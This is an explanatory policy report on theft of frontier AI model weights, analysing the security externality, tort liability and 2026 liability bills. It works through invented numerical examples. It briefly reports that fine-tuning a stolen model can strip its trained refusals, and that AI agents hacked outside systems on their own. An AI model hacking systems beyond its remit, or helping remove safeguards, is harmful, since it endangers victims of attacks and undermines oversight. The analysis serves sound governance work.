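# Policy instruments for internalizing the security externalities of frontier AI

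## What is the security gap at AI labs, and what would it mean to close it?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train frontier AI models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their day. Laws often call these companies "frontier developers", but most people in the field call them "labs". Each lab decides for itself how much to spend on protecting its models from theft. If it spends too little and a model is stolen, much of the damage can fall on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of a cyberattack or the citizens of a country that loses a military advantage. A government can respond by making labs pay for the harm that stolen models do, requiring a level of protection, sharing the cost of security, using its own counterintelligence agencies, or making access to computer chips and public contracts conditional on good security.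 The case for intervening rests on the economic concept of an externality, here the harm that a lab's decision does to others, and on a guess about how much of the loss from a theft falls outside the lab.

### What a thief gets

The most important thing for a lab to protect is its model weights, the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids paying. According to RAND (2024), a US research organization that has studied weight theft in detail, the thief would still need only computing power and the model's architecture, its structural plan. RAND put the cost of the computing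 power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Stealing a model's weights also bypasses most of the lab's safeguards. For a closed model, one whose weights the lab keeps to itself, many safeguards run on the lab's servers, such as filters that block requests, monitoring for abuse, and the ability to shut accounts. These aren't part of the weights, so a stolen copy doesn't include them. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do that partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out.

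Other safeguards are in the weights, because the lab trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can undo the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on chosen examples, and the lab cannot recall or patch a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled the refusals. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but a thief holds the same thing as someone who downloads a published model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns it. According to the same report, such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though the model may lose some beneficial abilities too.

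When a model's weights are stolen, some of the harm falls on the lab and the rest on other people. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights inside a chip's memory, describes the trained model as the entire product of many providers, which a competitor who obtained it could serve at negligible extra cost. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could also redistribute an unconstrained version at scale, and a rival country that stole weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Where criminals use a model to break into companies, the companies pay. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists payments by victims of ordinary cyberattacks, including $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023, and $19 million by a law firm in 2026. If a lab's stolen model made such attacks easier, the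 lab would not bear those costs.

The private loss from a theft is the harm to the lab, and the external loss is the harm to everyone else.

### How often it has happened

Nobody has a good count of how often frontier model weights have been stolen or leaked. On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights. Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (French version), notes that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no confirmed, publicly documented theft up to December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, "and arguably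 two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press coverage of models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. These counts need not conflict, since a leak by someone with legitimate access is different from a break-in.

Other incidents stopped short of stealing a model's weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported many cases in which Chinese companies trained their own systems on the answers of American models, which copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights.

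Such a thin record is weak evidence either way. Thefts can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a spy agency has good reason to keep quiet about them. Even if every theft came to light, there would be too few labs and years to estimate the risk precisely. If five labs each ran an independent 5 percent risk of theft per year, there would be a 46 percent chance of no thefts in three years. At a risk of 0.5 percent, the chance would be 93 percent. Three years without a theft is therefore compatible with both risks, although one is ten times the other.

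### Externalities, and what it means to internalize one

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who have no part in a decision and neither pay nor are paid for its effect on them. Pollution is the textbook example, since a factory owner considers the price of a filter but not the harm to the neighbors' health. Lab security also creates an externality, because the lab pays for all of it while part of the benefit goes to people outside the lab who are spared an attack.

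*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, calling catastrophic AI harms "massive negative externalities." Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage when the company is worth $800 billion. He has in mind a model that the company released, but the damage would exceed the company's value by just as much if the model had been stolen.

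The security gap is the difference between the security spending that is best for a lab and the spending that is best for society. A policy instrument closes the gap when it moves the lab's spending to the level that is best for society. The lab then internalizes the external loss from theft, meaning that it spends as much on security as it would if it bore the whole loss itself. This definition depends only on what the lab spends, so a court, an inspector or a subsidy could each bring it about.

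### A worked example

Take an imaginary lab. Every number about it is invented, and the only merit of the numbers is that they make the sums easy. Let *s* be the lab's yearly spending on security in millions of dollars. The chance that a thief gets the weights in a given year is

p(s) = 20% × e^(−s/100)

where e is about 2.718. With no spending at all the chance is 20 percent. The first $100 million brings it down to 7.4 percent and the next $100 million to 2.7 percent. Each extra million removes about a hundredth of whatever risk is left, so the early millions buy much more than the late ones.

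A theft costs the lab $2 billion (the private loss) and everyone else $18 billion (the external loss). The lab, counting only its own loss, wants the smallest possible sum of security spending and expected loss, where the expected loss is the loss multiplied by its chance. In millions of dollars:

lab's yearly cost = s + 2,000 × 0.20 × e^(−s/100) = s + 400 × e^(−s/100)

The cost is lowest where one more million on security saves exactly one million in expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

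1 − 4 × e^(−s/100) = 0, so e^(−s/100) = 1/4, so s = 100 × ln 4 ≈ 139

The lab spends $139 million and faces a theft risk of 20% ÷ 4, or 5 percent a year. For society the loss is the full $20 billion, and the only change to the calculation is that 400 becomes 4,000:

1 − 40 × e^(−s/100) = 0, so s = 100 × ln 40 ≈ 369

Society would want $369 million of spending and a risk of 0.5 percent (20% ÷ 40). The security gap is $230 million a year.

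| Yearly security spending | Chance of theft | Expected private loss | Expected external loss | Total yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $400m | $3,600m | $4,000m |
| $139m (best for the lab) | 5% | $100m | $900m | $1,139m |
| $369m (best for society) | 0.5% | $10m | $90m | $469m |
| $500m | 0.13% | $3m | $24m | $527m |

The lab in the second row has done its sums correctly. Spending another $1 million would cut its own expected loss by only $1 million, so it has no reason to spend more, although the same money would save other people $9 million. If it voluntarily spent $369 million, its own yearly cost would rise from $239 million to $379 million, while the rest of the world would gain $810 million. Very few boards would approve that, and shareholders might reasonably object if one did.

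The last row shows that perfect security is not socially optimal either, because each million spent beyond $369 million prevents less than $1 million of harm. A lab that spent $369 million would still lose its weights about once every two hundred years.

With this curve, the gap in millions of dollars is 100 times the natural logarithm of the total loss divided by the private loss. Here the ratio is ten, so the gap is about $230 million. If both losses doubled, the lab and society would each want to spend $69 million more, and the gap would stay the same. The gap therefore depends less on the size of the disaster than on the share of the loss that the lab bears.

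### Do real labs have such a gap?

The example assumes a gap by placing nine tenths of the loss outside the lab. The size of the gap at real labs is disputed, and a lab with a large private loss may have little or no gap. If the numbers were nearly reversed, with a private loss of $20 billion and an external loss of $2 billion, the lab would voluntarily spend $369 million, while the socially optimal amount would be $378 million. That difference is too small to justify creating a regulator.

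*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) gives arguments for and against intervention. The case against is that labs already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their intellectual property, several have published security frameworks, and many have the money and technical skill to carry them out. *CloakLM* describes the model as the whole product, which supports the case against, since a company that could lose its whole product has a strong reason to protect it.

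How strong a lab's incentive to protect its model weights is depends on who would steal them. A criminal who posts the weights online, or a competitor who sells access to them, takes the lab's customers. An intelligence service that copies the weights and quietly uses them to break into foreign networks may cause the lab no loss that it ever notices. The lab's own loss is then close to zero, while the loss to others may be very large. If that is right, the security gap is widest for state spies, who are also the hardest attackers to stop, and a lab could guard well against commercial theft while leaving most of the risk to the public in place.

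Two other considerations reduce the external loss itself. First, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stops growing and models improve by using far more computing for each answer. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a model of given ability, and would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model. This argument applies to a thief who wants to serve millions of users, but less to one who wants to plan a single attack. Second, open-weight models keep catching up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that they are less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks, so a thief could before long download for free part of what he steals today. If these considerations cut the external loss in the example from $18 billion to $3 billion, the socially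 optimal spending would be $230 million and the gap would fall to $92 million.

Competition, however, discourages labs from spending on security. Mitch and colleagues describe labs in a race that may treat security as a costly brake, and may hold back on it if they believe their rivals are doing so. High security does slow work down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the labs' defenses, spoke in the Financial Times in December 2026 of the real economic cost of steps such as cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers and limiting what staff can reach, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Much of the business that a slower lab loses goes to its rivals, so the loss is a cost to the lab but only partly a cost to society. If each dollar of security in the example also cost the lab a dollar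 of business in this way, the lab would stop at $69 million and run a 10 percent risk. The gap would be wider even though the external loss had not changed.

Public evidence about the labs' current protection is consistent with a security gap but doesn't prove one. The same Financial Times report, citing two people familiar with the matter, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which rank protection by the strongest attacker it can be expected to stop. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic conceded that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, and OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. A lab may be vulnerable to state hackers because it ignores other people's losses, but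 it may also be vulnerable because stopping them would cost more than even society would want to pay. Security experts in the World Journal's account blamed expense, competitive trade-offs and a lack of government involvement. Better incentives would help with the first two but do little about the third, because labs cannot buy the classified intelligence that governments hold.

It is also uncertain whether more security is always better for society. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that AI projects fall far short of security that could withstand a state, but it lists as an open question whether secrecy around AI development does harm by hiding it from other countries. Such harm would not appear in the lab's budget, and it would lower the amount of security spending that is best for society.

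### Five instruments and three tests

Governments that believe the gap exists have five main ways to narrow it. Strict liability requires a lab to pay for external losses even if it took all reasonable care. A security mandate legally requires a lab to reach a set level of protection. A subsidy uses tax money to make security cheaper but leaves the lab to decide how much protection to adopt. Government counterintelligence, which detects and disrupts foreign spies, lowers the chance of theft at any given level of lab spending, but it doesn't make the lab take external losses into account. Finally, governments can attach security conditions to things labs want, above all advanced chips and public contracts.

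Three tests make it possible to compare them on the same imaginary lab.

An instrument's information demand is what a government or court must know for it to work. Calculating the $369 million figure required knowing the private loss, the external loss and how spending lowers the chance of theft. For a real lab, all three are guesses, and the external loss is probably the least reliable because, as Mitch and colleagues observe, AI has little precedent for a private security lapse that did large harm to society. The instruments differ in which of these facts they need and who must find them.

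Enforcement covers who checks on the lab, what they can see, and what happens if the lab falls short. Inspectors have to examine a lab's defenses, because they would learn almost nothing by waiting for thefts. In any one year, 95 out of 100 labs like the one in the example would suffer no theft if each spent $139 million on security, and more than 99 would suffer none if each spent $369 million.

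A distortion is a harmful, unintended change in behavior that a policy instrument causes. Mitch and colleagues worry that strict standards could favor rich companies, keep small ones out of the market, and give an advantage to foreign competitors under looser rules. A lab may also look less hard for signs of a theft if admitting one is expensive.

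## Who would pay today if a stolen model caused harm?

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wronged them, already gives labs some reason to take other people's losses into account. In the United States it is mostly state law, made largely by judges case by case. American courts have rarely, if ever, decided whether a lab is liable when a thief uses its stolen model to injure people. Under present law the victims and their insurers would probably bear most of the loss, chiefly because the thief's crime comes between the lab's carelessness and the injury.

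Suppose someone copies the weights of the lab in the worked example, trains away the model's refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's network. Machines stop, patients are hurt, and some equipment is ruined. The thief owes damages for all of this, but the police never find him, or he works for a foreign government. So the patients and the hospital sue the lab for negligence. They must prove that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused their injuries, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

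### Duty and reasonable care

Duty is probably the easiest of these to prove. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a lab can therefore be liable today if it was negligent in "developing, storing, or releasing" a system that causes physical harm or property damage. "Storing" is the relevant word for theft. The duty easily covers the patients' injuries and the ruined equipment, but it is narrower for other kinds of loss, and the hospital's lost income fits less well. If a foreign army gained an advantage from the stolen model, no citizen could sue over it.

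Reasonable care is harder to assess. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The lab in the example fails this test at $139 million of yearly spending, since another $1 million would have saved other people $9 million. But a real court has no curve relating spending to risk, so it looks at statutes, industry standards and what other companies do. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, falling short of industry practice is strong evidence of negligence, while following the rules usually doesn't guarantee safety from a lawsuit.

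That approach works badly if every lab underspends for the same reason, because a lab that matches its rivals then looks careful. The theft itself doesn't prove carelessness either, since even the level of security spending that is best for society leaves some risk. A jury might find fault with a lab that left its weights on a poorly protected server, but it would hesitate to blame one that lost them to an intelligence service.

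### Proving that the lab's failure caused the injury

Victims first have to show that the stolen model was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal a bank customer's password. The customer may never learn that AI played any part, and the attacker has no reason to say where he got his model. The lab can also argue that he would have managed the same attack with an open-weight model, which is a serious argument if such models are less than a year behind the frontier.

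Next, the victims must show that reasonable care would have stopped the theft. The usual standard in American civil cases is "more likely than not". In the worked example, the lab's risk of theft is 5 percent if it spends $139 million on security and 0.5 percent if it spends $369 million. Assuming the extra spending never invites new thefts, it would stop nine out of ten of the thefts that succeed at the lower figure, so the victims easily meet the standard.

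A lab that spends $300 million is $69 million short of the best level, and its risk of theft is about 1 percent. The extra $69 million would have prevented just under half of the thefts it suffers, so a claim against it would fail on the usual standard, even in a court that knew every number.

### When a thief's crime breaks the chain

Even if the victims prove all of this, the lab will argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. A crime by someone else can be one, but courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen it. A defendant that stored something dangerous with poor security would have difficulty arguing that its theft was unforeseeable.

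Labs would struggle to claim they did not foresee a theft, since their published security frameworks partly address it. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about misuse in general, arguing that courts are more likely to find a danger foreseeable when companies have acknowledged it. They add that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported that experts at a congressional panel said liability may be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an AI agent to do wrong.

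The closest precedents concern explosives, and two state supreme courts reached opposite results.

*Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.*, which the Supreme Court of Alaska decided in 1978, arose from an explosion near Anchorage in December 1973. Four young men broke into a storage magazine that held about 80,000 pounds of explosives and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft from it a day or two earlier. The blast damaged buildings within two miles and some farther away. The owners of the magazine's contents could reasonably defend their own conduct, since the federal government had set the land aside for storing explosives and the magazine apparently met federal rules on location.

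The court held the companies liable without finding that they had been careless. It ruled that the thieves' act was not a superseding cause, for two reasons. The companies knew that intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before, so arson by thieves trying to hide a theft was not "highly extraordinary". And the danger of storing explosives is an explosion at the storage site, which is what happened. The court thought that a business that creates an unusual risk for its own benefit should bear the loss, rather than neighbors who had no part in it.

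The Supreme Court of Indiana considered a case of stolen dynamite in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc* (1981). Thieves took about forty sticks from the company's plant in Kentucky. Almost three weeks later, an explosion at a home in Indiana, roughly a hundred miles away, killed a twelve-year-old boy and injured his father and brother. A government chemist found that the residue matched samples of the company's explosives. The father sued the man he accused of setting the dynamite, and sued the company, alleging that it had stored the dynamite negligently.

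The Indiana court assumed that the company had been negligent and still ruled for it. The court held that the theft, the journey, the preparation of the charge and the trespass at the house together made a superseding cause. The judges relied on the distance, the three weeks, and the company's prompt report of the theft to federal authorities. They worried that without some limit, liability could continue indefinitely after a careless act. But in 1981 the court declined to rely on its own 1916 decision, which had thrown out a claim over blasting caps that a child took from a dilapidated shed, because Indiana had since passed detailed rules on storing explosives. The judges wrote that always excusing a negligent owner because of a theft would defeat those rules, and they limited the ruling to its facts.

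An intermediate court had sent the case to trial, and Justice DeBruler, dissenting, would have done the same. He compared it with a case about illegally supplied alcohol, in which the court had let a jury decide whether a drunk driver's accident was foreseeable. He argued that stolen dynamite is even more likely to endanger others.

### Are model weights like dynamite?

A stolen model looks more like the Indiana dynamite than the Alaska magazine. The harm happens later and away from where the weights were stored, after the thief has set the model up and chosen a target. The Supreme Court of Indiana treated that kind of sequence as a break in the chain of causation.

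The comparison is weaker in other ways, and some of the differences help the victims. A thief can send a copied model across the world in hours, so a distance of a hundred miles and a delay of three weeks matter much less than they did in 1975. Unlike dynamite, weights can be copied without limit and reused, which makes storing them carefully more valuable but also strengthens the fear of endless liability. The Kentucky company noticed that its dynamite was missing and reported it within a day, whereas a lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

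DeBruler's argument, however, applies less well to model weights than to explosives. Almost any use of stolen dynamite is dangerous, whereas a competitor might steal a model only to sell ordinary access to it. What the lab knew would matter too. The six earlier break-ins weakened the Alaska defendants' case, and a lab's records of past attempts to steal its weights could weaken its own. If the labs list such attempts in their answers to Ro Khanna's letters, those answers could later become evidence.

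Under these two opinions, a lab would have the better argument in most states. It could still lose, because the Indiana ruling is narrow, and a jury that heard about repeated intrusions and ignored warnings might see the theft as exactly what good security was meant to prevent.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The Alaska plaintiffs did not have to prove carelessness because the court applied strict liability. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. If storing frontier model weights counted as such an activity, victims would not have to prove that the lab was careless either. They would still have to trace the harm to the lab's model and convince the court that the theft did not relieve the lab of liability.

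The usual test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by American judges, lawyers and scholars. It lists six factors, and a court need not find all of them. The Supreme Court of Alaska preferred a flat rule of strict liability for explosives, but it also applied the factors and reached the same result. The right-hand column below is a rough guess at how the factors would apply to a lab.

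| Factor | Explosives near Anchorage, according to the Supreme Court of Alaska | Frontier model weights at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Present | Unclear, with no confirmed public theft up to December 2025 |
| Harm likely to be great | Present | Plausible for models that help with cyberattacks or weapons |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Present | Probably present for state spies, less so for ordinary criminals |
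| Not a common activity | Present, since few firms do it | Present, since only a handful of labs do it |
| Unsuitable place | Arguable | Hardly relevant, since a thief can use a copy anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Counted toward liability | Labs would dispute it strongly |

A court could rule either way on this list, but two further points favor the lab. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are reluctant to add activities to the category and usually don't apply strict liability to dangerous objects that have left the defendant's control. A stolen model has left the lab's control. The law professor Ryan Calo also thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

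States disagree about whether strict liability applies even to stored explosives. New Mexico's model jury instruction (NMOneSource, *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*) makes people who use explosives liable regardless of care, but leaves storage to negligence and nuisance law. The Indiana judges also rejected Alaska's flat rule and wanted to decide each case on its circumstances. If some courts won't apply strict liability to stored explosives, they are unlikely to apply it to a server that holds an AI model.

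### How much the lab would pay

Victims who win in court may still not recover all their losses, because judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms and nobody can collect more than the lab has. In Dean Ball's example, where the damage far exceeds the company's value, the victims could collect at most 16% of their losses. When a harm is spread over many people in many states, some of them won't find it worthwhile to sue.

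Suppose that $12 billion of the imaginary lab's $18 billion external loss is bodily injury and property damage, and that victims can trace the harm to the lab's model half the time and win one in five of those cases. The lab would then expect to pay $1.2 billion after a theft. This would raise its own loss from $2 billion to $3.2 billion and its best security spending from $139 million to about $186 million, so present law would close about a fifth of the security gap. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation ignores that a more careful lab would also be harder to sue, but the gap would stay large under most similar guesses.

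### Should courts change the rules?

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) argues that negligence suits general-purpose models because it is flexible and accounts for a model's benefits to people outside the lab. Making the lab pay for every harm, when most of the benefits go to others, could discourage activities that are good on balance. Other legal scholars have often argued that AI needs something stronger than negligence. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the earlier piece on tort law, so the two works are not independent.

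This argument is stronger for released models than for stolen ones. A lab that stops customers from misusing a model will usually block some useful requests too, but securing the weights better has little effect on customers beyond some delay and expense. Strict liability for theft would therefore put fewer of the benefits at risk. The next section covers whether it would also make labs more secure.

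Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. The second would send a case to the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The first change might help someone defrauded by a stolen model. The second would do little for people harmed by a stolen model, because a model that follows the thief's orders is not malfunctioning.

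He also argues that the threat of lawsuits gives labs a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their own models, though society depends on them to do both. No change in liability rules, in his view, can fix this. The same problem applies to theft, since a lab that searches hard for intruders may be collecting evidence against itself. He concludes that the country urgently needs regulation that works before harm occurs.

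Van der Merwe and colleagues would also choose regulation if they had to pick one. They still want tort law alongside it, because courts can judge new technology case by case and because an industry finds it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. One drawback of tort law is that a claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and most cases settle before a court issues a ruling that could guide later ones.

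### What the 2026 bills would change

Lawmakers made several liability proposals in 2026, mostly in response to AI agents that hacked outside systems on their own. The proposals barely address theft. As of mid-October, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

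Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. It would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. None of the provisions MeriTalk lists mentions theft. If a stolen model were used for hacking, the thief would be the operator, and the case against the lab would depend on whether "reasonable safeguards" include protecting the weights. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal on November 9.

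The House draft of October 7 might matter more to the hospital's patients. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, which include people hurt by a thief, to sue AI developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, also describes it as draft legislation to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. Neither account mentions theft. The draft would help the patients if it made causation easier to prove, but if it only made fault easier to prove, the lab could still argue that the thief caused the harm.

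Two other federal proposals treat AI more like a product. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow both negligence and strict liability claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system. That could make the thief liable alongside the lab, but victims could not collect from a thief nobody can find. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm wrote in late March.

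The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. A weakness of this approach is that it can exempt harm caused by a substantial modification of the system, as in a federal strict liability bill described in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A thief who retrains a stolen model to remove its refusals has arguably modified it substantially, so the lab could escape liability.

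Of the proposals, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) comes closest to covering theft. It is a template for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The act would make labs strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure, so the act would cover the hospital only if the attack met one of these thresholds.

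The template does not mention theft, and its wording leaves unclear whether the lab would be liable. Liability covers harm from any frontier model, and a lab stays responsible for models that others derive from its own through fine-tuning, so it would remain responsible even if the thief retrained the model. But the list of abnormally dangerous activities includes development, training and release, and not storage. The template also excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause, so a lab could argue the Indiana case again. The thief would owe nothing under the template unless he were a frontier developer himself, though he would remain liable under other law.

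Not every proposal would help victims. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that Illinois' SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would limit a developer's liability for disasters of a similar size if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A lab that was merely careless with its weights could then owe nothing for the worst outcomes. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had discussed combining a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. If the override covered judge-made tort law, it could replace the patients' current negligence claim.

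The European Union has gone further on defective software, but it is unclear whether its rules cover stolen models. Its new product liability directive applies from December 2026 and will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios. Claimants need not prove fault, but they must show that the product was defective, and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market. A lab whose unreleased model was stolen would therefore have a strong defense. A lab that already sold access to the model could still argue that it never placed the stolen copy on the market. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so each country's own law still governs claims based on a lab's carelessness.

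## Would strict liability make labs spend more on security?

Strict liability, under which a lab pays for harm even if it was careful, would probably make labs spend more on security. The effect would be smaller than in theory because victims often couldn't trace the harm to a lab and some labs couldn't afford to pay for it. A law meant to cover theft would also have to stop courts from ruling that the thief's crime ends the lab's responsibility.

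### Why it works in theory

Suppose that every victim of the imaginary lab's stolen model sues, wins and collects in full. A theft then costs the lab $20 billion instead of $2 billion, since it owes the $18 billion external loss on top of its own. Its yearly cost in millions of dollars becomes s + 4,000 × e^(−s/100), which is also the yearly cost to society. The lab therefore spends $369 million a year on security out of self-interest.

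Strict liability can make labs spend more on security without the government knowing how spending lowers the risk, or whether the next million should go on vetting staff or isolating servers, because each lab works that out for itself. A court has to measure the harm, but only after it has happened. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that labs know far more about their systems than regulators do, and that the way to make them use this knowledge is to charge them for harm whether or not they followed best practice. Replying to a critic on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, he added that the government's limited expertise is a reason to prefer liability over detailed rules.

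Strict liability also affects decisions that negligence law doesn't examine. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. A court hearing a negligence claim over stolen weights would likewise ask how well the lab guarded them, but probably not whether it should have kept a dangerous old model on its servers at all. A lab that has to pay for every theft has a reason to consider whether to keep the model.

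Anthropic has argued for a weaker rule than strict liability. In a letter on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, it accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil replied that best practice may not be good enough while the technical problems remain unsolved. This objection also applies to theft, since a lab could match the rest of the industry and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

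### Harm that nobody can trace

Victims would still have to show that the attacker used this lab's model. Suppose they can trace the harm half the time and win half of those cases. The lab then pays for one theft in four, so its expected damages are $4.5 billion and its total expected loss from a theft is $6.5 billion. With the curve in the example, the lab's best spending in millions is 100 times the natural logarithm of that total divided by $500 million:

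s = 100 × ln(6,500 / 500) = 100 × ln 13 ≈ 256

The lab spends $256 million, and the chance of theft is 20% ÷ 13, or about 1.5 percent a year. The worst harms may be the hardest to trace, because the attackers most likely to do great damage are also good at hiding where their tools came from.

### A lab that cannot pay

Economists call someone judgment-proof if he cannot pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. In its simplest case, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would cost him $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident. The socially best level of care minimizes *x* plus *p(x)* times the harm, but a judgment-proof injurer who weighs only his average costs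 minimizes *x* plus *p(x)* times his own assets.

An injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm he could cause takes too little care, and with few enough assets he takes none. He may also take up an activity he should have avoided. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

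Suppose the imaginary lab is worth $10 billion and loses $2 billion when a thief takes its weights, leaving $8 billion for victims. Even if every victim can trace the harm, the lab stands to lose $10 billion from a theft rather than $20 billion. It spends 100 × ln 20, or $300 million, on security and runs a 1 percent risk of theft. If victims also win only one time in four, the lab expects to pay $2 billion in damages after a theft, so it spends $208 million and runs a 2.5 percent risk.

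| Rule | Expected damages per theft | Lab's yearly spending | Chance of theft | Total yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $139m | 5% | $1,139m |
| Strict liability, victims win one time in four, lab can pay at most $8bn | $2bn | $208m | 2.5% | $708m |
| Strict liability, victims win one time in four | $4.5bn | $256m | 1.5% | $564m |
| Strict liability, lab can pay at most $8bn | $8bn | $300m | 1% | $500m |
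| Strict liability, victims always win and collect | $18bn | $369m | 0.5% | $469m |

In the table, strict liability with both limits in place closes only 30 percent of the security gap but removes almost two thirds of the avoidable cost to society, because the first extra millions spent on security prevent the most thefts. This result depends on the shape of the invented curve. If cheap measures did little against a capable thief and only an expensive program stopped him, a rule that closed part of the gap might achieve almost nothing.

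Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability when the injurer can't pay in full. Suppose a court knows that $369 million is the right amount to spend on security, and excuses any lab that spends it. The lab with $8 billion would then owe nothing if it spent $369 million, and its total yearly cost would be $379 million, including its own expected loss. If it spent $300 million and stayed liable, its cost would be $400 million. It would therefore comply, as would any lab able to pay more than about $6.1 billion. This is because meeting the standard frees a lab from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely.

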